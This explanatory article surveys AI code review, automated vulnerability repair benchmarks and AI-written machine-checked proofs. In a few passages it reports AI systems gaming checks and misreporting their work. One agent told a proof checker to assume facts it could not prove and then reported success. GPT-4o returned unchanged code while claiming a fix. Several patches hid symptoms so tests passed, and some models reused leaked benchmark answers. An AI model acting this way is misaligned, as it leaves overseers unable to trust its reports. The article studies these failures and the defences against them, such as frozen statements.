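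Combining reviewers helped more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently of each other, the pair would have found about 64%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

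On the Python modules alone, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4, with an F1 score of 40.7% against 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found a few more errors but raised more false alarms. The comparison covered only ten modules, so the difference means little.

Song's design also can't fully test for shared blind spots, because Claude planted the errors on purpose and a blind spot consists of errors the writer doesn't recognise. The original outputs of Claude's reviews no longer exist, and the automatic scoring may have given Claude too little credit because many of its reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean.

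A cleaner experiment, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used errors that the models made naturally. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming contest problems, then had both models review every draft. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to submit either the original draft or a corrected version as the final program. Hidden tests then graded that program.

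| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

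GPT-5.5 repaired almost two-thirds of its own failures, so having a model review its own code can be quite useful. Claude repaired a few more of them, but this may be because Claude is the better programmer on these problems. Using a different model to review Claude's drafts had no advantage. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of the ten failures, and GPT-5.5 broke many more working programs than Claude did.

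Xiang and colleagues noticed that helpful reviews tended to correct one small fault, while harmful ones replaced a sound approach with a new one. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. The instructions given to the reviewer may have encouraged such rewrites, since it always had to produce a program and never decided separately whether the draft needed changing. At least one correction only removed stray formatting that had stopped the tests from reading the draft.

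The two experiments favour choosing a reviewer for its strength first and for being a different model second. Adding a weaker model because it comes from another company can make the result worse. Clearing the conversation doesn't change which errors a model can recognise, though it is easy and seems harmless.

The study by Kumar and colleagues is another reason not to expect too much from using a variety of models. All five models found something in 55 of the 150 changes, and none found anything in 19. The study's results for combined reviews are harder to trust, because recall falls when a second model's findings are added to the first's, which is impossible if every finding is kept.

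### When reviewers reject correct code

GPT-5.5's damage to Claude's programs is an example of a wider problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each solution met the written requirement.

Four of the five models are old or small. The most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On HumanEval, a set of short exercises, it accepted only 2.4% of the buggy programs but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. On MBPP, a second set, it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, since a short description can have more than one sensible reading.

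Asking for more detail mostly made the models stricter. When Claude also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, it accepted 0.6% of the buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 36.0% of the correct ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, went from rejecting 26.2% of the correct programs to rejecting 73.2%.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the five models gave for 4,190 mistaken rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. For example, a reviewer might reject a correct `page_count` because it doesn't handle a negative number of orders, which never occurs.

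Wrongly rejecting correct code becomes a bigger problem as code improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are buggy, and a reviewer rejects 36% of the correct functions and nearly all the buggy ones. It rejects about 342 correct functions and 50 buggy ones, so only about 13% of its rejections are right. If better writing reduces the number of buggy functions to 10, only about 3% are right. The reviewer's error rates haven't changed, but developers have much more reason to ignore it.

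Running the code removes many of these mistakes. Jin and Chen tested each proposed fix by running the original program and the "fixed" one on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. They overturned the rejection of the original if both programs passed and behaved identically, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passed and the fix failed. They upheld the rejection if only the fix passed.

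On HumanEval, this filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. (An earlier run with the same kind of instructions gave 36.0% instead of 46.0%, so these rates can shift by ten points between runs.) The filter needs good tests, which the benchmark supplied but a newly written function may lack. If a buggy program passes weak tests, the filter will overturn a correct rejection.

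## How well models repair the bugs they find

AI models can now repair many of the bugs that they or other reviewers find, and in controlled tests they usually stop the failure they were given. It is harder to tell whether a patch (a change meant to fix a bug) has removed the cause of the failure.

### From a failing input to a patch

Most automatic repair systems follow the same loop. To fix the shop's `page_count`, the agent first reproduces the failure by running the function with 20 orders and getting 3 pages instead of 2. It then traces the wrong answer to the line that always adds 1. It writes a patch and reruns the failing case along with the project's existing tests. If anything fails, it uses the error message to try again.

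Suppose the agent writes this, where the percent sign gives the remainder of a division:

```
def page_count(orders, size):
    pages = orders // size
    if orders % size > 0:
        pages = pages + 1
    if pages > 100:
        pages = 100
    return pages
```

The function now returns 2 for 20 orders. It still returns 3 for 25 orders and 100 for 5,000, so the old tests pass too. But it now returns 0 pages for a customer with no orders. It used to return 1, and the specification requires at least 1. None of the three tests covers this case.

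An agent can also hide the symptom. It could leave the count wrong and make the website skip any page without orders. The blank page would disappear, but a label such as "page 1 of 3" would still be wrong.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is unusually informative because it measured how well systems found and fixed bugs in the same code. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model use. A system proved it had found a vulnerability by producing an input that triggered it. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one input was less likely to count.

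DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results, and DARPA (2024) gives the counts for the semifinal a year earlier.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

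Teams improved much more at finding vulnerabilities than at patching them. The share of vulnerabilities that no team found fell from 63% to 14%, while the share of found vulnerabilities that no team patched fell only from 32% to 20%. The rules had also become more favorable to patching, since in the semifinal a team could patch only vulnerabilities it had triggered itself. Both columns count a vulnerability as found or patched if any team succeeded, so no single system necessarily did this well.

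Ordinary engineering problems caused part of the shortfall in the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that one team's system had a bug in the part that submitted patches, and that the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through. Seven of the eleven vulnerabilities that teams found but didn't patch were in one project, Apache POI, where the winning system wasn't running. Some of those seven were also hard to fix. When the researchers gave two standard coding agents the triggering inputs under ideal conditions, the agents correctly patched only three.

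The teams also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11 (61%), while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12 (48%). Both shares are lower than the share of planted vulnerabilities that the teams patched. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches in its count were for Java programs and that the teams patched none of the six unplanted vulnerabilities in C programs. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

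DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. The presentation shows that this is the cost per success of any kind, not just per patch, so it also counts finding an input that triggers a bug or giving a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real vulnerabilities they patched, though this includes the cost of searching and of seven teams doing much of the same work. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

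### Wrong patches that pass

Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand the patches written by the two standard agents, Claude Code and a simple agent specialised in security. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Claude Code wrote 53 patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program compiled, no longer failed on the triggering input and passed its other tests. Of these, 20 (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of the security agent's 57 passing patches (46%).

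Some patches hid the symptom. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would add a fixed limit on repetitions instead of correcting the condition that kept the loop going. Other patches blocked one route to the bug but left another open. One patch for software that unpacks archives was meant to stop attackers from using links to reach files outside the archive. It rewrote the links when it should only have checked where they led. Another patch stopped a crash by removing the instruction that released some memory, so the program would slowly use more and more memory.

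In the competition, the winner's patches were right 84% of the time, but two other teams' patches were right only 32% and 23% of the time, mostly because those teams submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test patches on several inputs that trigger the bug, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or have a model criticise the patch. One team that fuzzed for five minutes had no wrong patches, though it may also have fixed easier bugs.

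How much a passing test means depends on whether the tests cover the bug. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 past changes from eight open-source C projects, made up of 187 bug fixes and 25 small new features. For each change, a model received the file, the name of the function to change and the original developer's description, and had a single try. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and two small models that run on a laptop, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models, but the results on testing are more useful.

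GPT-4o's patches passed their project's tests in 124 of the 143 cases where the researchers could run them. But two people who inspected all 212 patches judged only 69 correct. Nine of those were in a project without tests, so at most 60 of the 124 passing patches, less than half, were correct. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, all 56 patches that the researchers could test passed, although only 10 of the 75 patches for FFmpeg were correct.

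Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the old tests pass whether or not the bug is still there. In 15 cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, sometimes while stating confidently that it had fixed the problem. In another case, a function failed to release memory in two places and GPT-4o corrected only one. An automatic scanner gave 159 warnings about GPT-4o's code and 61 about the human versions, but it can't tell whether a patch does what the developer asked for.

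GPT-4o did better on new features (52% correct) than on bug fixes (30%), even though the features typically took 15 lines and the fixes only 4. Chong and colleagues suggest that a fix is harder because the model first has to understand the existing function and find the fault in it.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

For most of 2024 and 2025, the standard measure of AI repair was SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes from a problem that somebody reported and a developer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to correct the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the benchmark with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500.

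The best models solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in early 2025. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests often required a detail missing from the bug report. In one task, a correct fix would fail unless the model named a new function `get_annotation`.

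Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score about 84%, so a model scoring 80.9% would have little room to improve. But some models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from a later release of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

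OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, and the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and human reviewers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. Some models also copied the answer from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

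One successor is DeepSWE, which has 113 newly written tasks from 91 open-source projects. Its graders check what the program does rather than how the model wrote it. GPT-5.5 led with 70% when the benchmark came out in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 79.0% on a revised version, the top score in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

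Scores are much lower on private company code. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best model in September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The tasks involve work such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems, and the code and its solutions have never been public. But there are only ten tasks, so replacing two or three could change the score a lot. Like DeepSWE, Real-SWE also includes work other than fixing bugs.

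### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, care about more than whether a patch passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

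The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did.

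Not all of the passing patches that maintainers rejected had bugs. Some were rejected for clumsy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor normally can. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

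METR also found weak evidence that the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date.

### Models that check their own repairs

In 2023, Theo Olausson and colleagues studied whether models such as GPT-4 could repair their own programs. Once the researchers accounted for the extra attempts that repair required, the gains were often small, and sometimes there were none. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the mistake, which suggested that the models' main weakness was diagnosing their own errors.

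Models have improved a good deal since then. GPT-5.5 repaired most of its own failing contest programs without running them, and agents can now learn from error messages too. But having a model check its own work at every step still seems to achieve little. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent takes about 46 steps per task, such as opening a file, editing a line or running a test. To check a step, the system generates alternatives and a model picks the best one before the agent continues.

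With no checking, an agent running the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47% of the tasks. In a preliminary trial, checking every step gave 76.0% at 2.3 times the cost, while checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, gave 76.6% at 1.3 times the cost. That gain is about six tasks out of 500 and may be due to chance, since scores could vary by more than a point between runs. Still, there was no sign that checking the other 96% of steps was worth the added cost. In the main experiments, MiniMax-M2.7 chose among three options at every step and solved 75.27%, slightly fewer than with no checking. A small model trained to judge steps raised the score to 77.20% while checking 3.4% of steps and adding 9% to the cost.

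Another of their comparisons is a better test of whether models can recognise a good repair. MiniMax-M2.7 made three complete attempts at each task, and at least one passed in 82.2% of tasks. When the model had to choose among its attempts, the one it chose passed in only 75.85%. Choosing correctly every time would have gained it almost seven points, but it gained less than half a point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 1.7 points out of a possible 8. Some of the shortfall comes from the benchmark, since no judge could know that hidden tests require a particular function name, but flawed tests are unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

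### Fixes that span several files

There is little direct evidence on how success changes with the number of files a fix touches. Chong and colleagues used only changes to a single function. Even within that limit, the functions GPT-4o changed correctly were shorter, averaging 50 lines compared with 106 for the ones it got wrong.

Results from the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that the distance between a bug's cause and the crash also affects how well models repair it. The standard agents mostly succeeded where the crash report pointed directly to the fault and the surrounding code was enough to work out a fix. When the cause was far from the crash, they tended to patch the place where the program crashed.

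SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to 107 lines across 4.1 files on average, according to devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*. In METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified, the human fixes averaged about 17 lines. When leading models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 59.1%. Larger fixes probably explain some of that gap, and so do leaked answers, which were more common on the older benchmark. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro later reached 80.3%, so any difficulty the extra files caused in early 2026 didn't last long.

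### Repair compared with finding

Writing a patch that passes the tests no longer seems to be the main difficulty. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired most bugs when given an input that triggered them, but far fewer when it had to find them itself. The rates for finding and patching were closer in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the competing systems found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 80% of those they found.

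Repair rates are lower when a patch must be correct as well as passing. Suppose a system finds 86% of the vulnerabilities in a program and writes a passing patch for 80% of those, but 38% of the passing patches are wrong, as Claude Code's were. The system then correctly fixes 0.86 × 0.80 × 0.62, or about 43%, of the vulnerabilities. Newer models probably write fewer wrong patches, and a system that tries many inputs would catch some of the rest. But an undetected wrong patch can do more damage than a known, unpatched bug, because people stop looking for the bug once it seems fixed. In open-source projects, checking for wrong patches adds to a backlog of unpatched findings.

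## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Machine-checked proofs cover every input, including those that a patch handles wrongly but its tests don't check. People used to take so long to write these proofs that few projects could use them, but AI has recently made them much faster to produce. Someone still has to check that the proof establishes the right property.

### How a small checker can accept a long proof

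Making verified software takes a specification, a program, a proof that connects the two, and a checker that accepts or rejects the proof.

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. A function adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n, one at a time. The specification says that for any n of at least 0, the result must be n(n + 1)/2. The proof rests on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round its loop. Here the invariant is that after the program has added the numbers up to i, the total is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both i and the total are 0. If it is true for some i, adding the next number gives

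**i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2**

which is the same statement for i + 1. The loop stops when i reaches n, so the result is right for every n.

In Dafny, the author writes the invariant and a program called a solver searches for the remaining steps of the proof. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, the author usually has to supply more of the steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a kernel should be only a few thousand lines long, so that people can inspect all of it. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, lists several kernels written separately in different languages. A false proof that gets through one kernel because of a bug is unlikely to get through the others.

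If the proof checker's kernel is sound, it rejects any wrong proof, so nobody needs to read the proofs it accepts, even if they are a million lines long. But an AI can still cheat by weakening the specification or adding an unproved assumption. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that couldn't prove some facts about its cryptographic code, so it told the checker to assume them and then reported success. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) block both tricks by freezing the statement to be proved and rejecting any proof that uses an assumption from outside an approved list.

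### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose the specification of a sorting function says only that the result must be in order, with no item larger than the one after it. This function meets the specification:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a sound checker will accept a proof that the function is correct. If the result must also be as long as the input, the function could return a list of zeros. If the result and the input must also contain the same values, the function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification needs to require that each value appear exactly as often in the result as in the input. With this condition and the ordering rule, every list of numbers has only one correct result.

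Even this specification doesn't cover speed. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming contest problems into Dafny and had an AI system write both the programs and the proofs. It succeeded on 75 of the 100 easy problems, but only 32 of those 75 verified programs passed the contest's original tests. Of the rest, 39 ran out of time, 4 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Of 52 verified programs for medium problems, only 6 passed. Some of the slowness came from converting Dafny programs into Python, but the system had also chosen slow methods that were easy to prove correct.

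De Moura suggests a shortcut for writing specifications. A person and an AI write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining item.

### Benchmark scores and why languages differ

DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs stripped of the invariants and other hints that the solver needs. A model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. Claude 3 Opus achieved the best result in 2024, 68%. In 2026, Breen and colleagues' system AxDafny reached 92.7% using Gemini 3.1 Pro. AxDafny passes the checker's error messages back to the model and allows up to 20 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 68.5% in a single attempt, so the checker's feedback makes a large difference.

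Writing a program and its proof from scratch is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust). It tests nine models from 2025, mostly with five attempts per task. The last column of the table covers only the tasks from Verina, a set of 189 short problems originally written for Lean.

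| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | At least one, Verina tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% | 87% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% | 47% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% | 25% |

The tasks in the last column are nearly the same in all three languages, so an easier mix of problems can't explain Dafny's lead. Dafny's whole numbers can be as large as necessary, and its solver finds many of the proof steps. Rust stores numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a Verus proof also has to show that they never grow too large. Verus is also newer, so models have fewer examples to learn from. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did poorly in Lean mainly because their training covered Lean mathematics more than Lean programs. The models also received the state of an unfinished proof only five times per task, while a person using Lean sees it constantly.

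Models have since become much better at Lean. In March, *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the share of Verina tasks solved at small budgets from 15% to 55%. By August, *P³* (2026) had reached 74.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 by planning the program and the proof together. In October, Ganguly and colleagues settled all 189 tasks using Anthropic's Fable 5. Their system's job was easier in one respect, because the program was already fixed and it only had to prove or disprove a statement about it. A disproof counted as success, which makes sense for a checker because it shows that the program doesn't meet the specification.

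AI can now write machine-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems. According to a timeline by Lean FRO, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A month earlier, OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs with its results on ten research-level problems. Such work used to take teams of people many years. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, so it is fairly easy to see that Lean has checked the right claim. This is harder to see for an operating system, because its specification can run to thousands of lines.

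### A million lines of proof about a kernel

The largest AI-written proof about software concerns xv6, a small operating system kernel that people wrote for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify the kernel's binary, compiled from 6,657 lines of code. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines in the proof language Rocq, or 190 for every line of kernel code.

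Under one of the resulting theorems, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem holds with eight processor cores running at once, and even if the power fails at any moment. It doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, so a computer that froze would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the weak sorting specification. The researchers therefore also ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. They didn't prove that one process can't leak data to another.

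The project took 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. They don't report their hours, but two people working full time for 102 days would put in less than seven person-months. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original verification of seL4, another operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The two proofs cover different properties, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much less work a proof now takes.

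The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program that runs on it and two in the tools that describe the processor. One kernel bug was in the command that stops a process. When given process number 0, the command marked an unused slot, and the next process to occupy that slot died as soon as it started. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules, but the researchers noticed it because an accurate specification of the command would have had to include this strange behaviour.

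Although nobody has to read the 1.27 million lines, someone does have to read the definitions to know what the theorem means. These take up 4,627 lines, and the theorem also relies on an existing processor model of about 21,000 lines. Together they are longer than the kernel itself. However, much of this text describes hardware, so other projects could reuse it, and it doesn't have to grow when the kernel does.

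Keeping the proof up to date also took fairly little effort. Any change to the kernel's source code moves things around in the compiled version and breaks many proofs. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents typically needed two prompts and 35 minutes to repair the proofs. The longest repair took about 12 hours, because the kernel had gained a new check and the specification had to change too.

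### Bugs outside the proved part

Agents have also written new software along with its proofs. Philipp, at the German security company secunet, supervised agents that built encryption and secure messaging software. The software contains 77,700 lines of code, nearly all written by agents, and the checker confirmed 49,280 facts about it. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use in total. One of them, FrodoKEM, is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It took six hours of supervision, which replaced about six weeks of work by a junior developer.

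For most modules, the proofs show only that the program never crashes from errors such as reading past the end of its memory, not that it calculates the right answer. Ordinary tests found bugs in two modules whose code had passed every proof. The FrodoKEM module had a routine that was correct for the smallest version of the method and wrong for the larger ones. In the module for SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of a secret key. The connection seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried it with another program, OpenSSH.

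Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude write lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. This took about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). lean-zip's main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Functions that only copied their input would satisfy this theorem too, so it matters that lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests.

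*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code of lean-zip after its proofs were removed. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and that the proofs had assumed was correct. They also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had never been verified. The file was labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program tried to reserve enough memory for it.

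### Size and dependencies

Success rates fall when programs get longer or depend on more surrounding code. Bursuc and colleagues found that success declined as solutions grew longer, even though most of their tasks need fewer than 100 lines. The length of the specification predicted success less well, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. On the contest problems that Breen and colleagues translated, success fell from 75% on easy problems to 52% on medium and 28% on hard ones.

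Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test after solving nearly all the tasks in existing ones. They had a model write Rust solutions to coding exercises, then translated them into Lean. Proofs about these programs must handle numeric overflow, failed operations and changing memory, which simpler benchmarks mostly leave out. The system that settled every Verina task proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about the programs, with 30 minutes for each. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because the pipeline deliberately generates some false statements, which can't be proved.

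In real projects, a proof often depends on facts proved in other files. *KVerus* (2026) reports that proofs in one such project averaged 195 lines, compared with 10 in a benchmark of single files. Its system succeeded on 183 of 359 tasks from three projects, or 51%. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested earlier systems on 500 tasks from Lean projects and found that long chains of dependencies reduced success most. Giving the systems the right supporting material helped, but they still failed often. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes an AI system that re-proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. People had already done a large part of the job by dividing the work into those theorems.

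The xv6 proof is far larger than any of these tasks, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich did much of the work of dividing it into parts themselves. They found that agents were good at completing proofs but bad at choosing abstractions, the simplified descriptions that keep the details of one part of a proof out of another. When an agent tried to verify the file system, its specifications described individual disk blocks and became so long that it couldn't finish. It succeeded once the researchers made it describe files and directories instead. On several other tasks, agents added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof.

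Good specifications also limit how fast the work of proof grows as a program gets larger. In the xv6 project, the proof of each function relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls. If a programmer rewrites one function and it still meets its specification, the proofs of its callers still hold. A program with 400 parts then needs about 400 proofs, rather than a check of all 79,800 pairs. This is one of the best reasons to expect proof to work for large programs, provided somebody can find specifications that separate the parts cleanly.

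### Whether models specify the right thing

CLEVER, a set of 161 short problems in Lean, tests whether models can write specifications themselves. A model must turn an English description into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems completed one problem.

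Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59 of the 161 problems solved, and most of the remaining failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. The researchers found arguable errors in 80 of the human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all the findings. In another 13 cases, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, as when the shop didn't make clear what it wanted for a customer with no orders. On problems without such errors, the best system succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

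Claude wrote specifications that agents themselves judged valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, which looks much better than the human record. The researchers inspected Claude's work, but they and the agents could have overlooked the same mistake. The problems are also short exercises with clear descriptions.

Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and that AI had translated another 15% poorly from one language to another. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they make up a larger share of successes than of attempts. Suppose 10 of 100 specifications are too weak, and a model proves all of those but only half of the sound ones. Then 10 of its 55 successes, or 18%, prove less than intended.

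Moving a proof to another language carries a similar risk. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents spent six weeks moving CompCert, a C compiler that people had proved correct, from Rocq to Lean. The original code and proofs run to 149,038 lines. Lean can confirm that the new proofs are valid, but if an agent mistranslated a theorem, Lean would check the wrong one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reduces this risk by requiring a proof that each translated statement is equivalent to the original. It covers the 1,276 statements of a textbook, and AI completed 97% of them without help, its developers write in the Lean Zulip chat archive. The project took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

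A vacuous theorem can also go unnoticed in a serious project. Late in the work on xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether everything was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk instead of the one left by the crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. The checker had accepted the theorem's proof, but the researchers still had to fix the theorem.

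Attempting a proof can also reveal an error in the specification. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of a proof about a processor design. They noticed an error in the specification, gave examples of the forbidden behaviour it allowed, and proposed the right correction. Agents are more likely to notice an error when the specification requires something false, because the proof then fails, than when it requires too little and the proof succeeds.

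### Will verification become routine?

De Moura thinks so, at least for the software that everything else depends on. He argues that cost was always the main obstacle, and that AI is removing it. Claude had no special training in proofs when it wrote lean-zip, so he expects further improvements in general-purpose models to make verification easier. Engineers would spend their time deciding what software should do, while AI wrote both the code and the proof. He also thinks that writing a specification, though not always easy, is easier than writing an efficient program.

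Events since his February 2026 essay mostly support him on cost. He pointed out then that Anthropic's agents had built a 100,000-line C compiler that nobody could yet prove correct. By November, agents had moved all of CompCert to Lean, though they had the original proofs to follow. Proof can also find bugs that a good reviewer misses. Category Labs, a blockchain company, says its verification work found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked in review, although the company chose which examples to publish.

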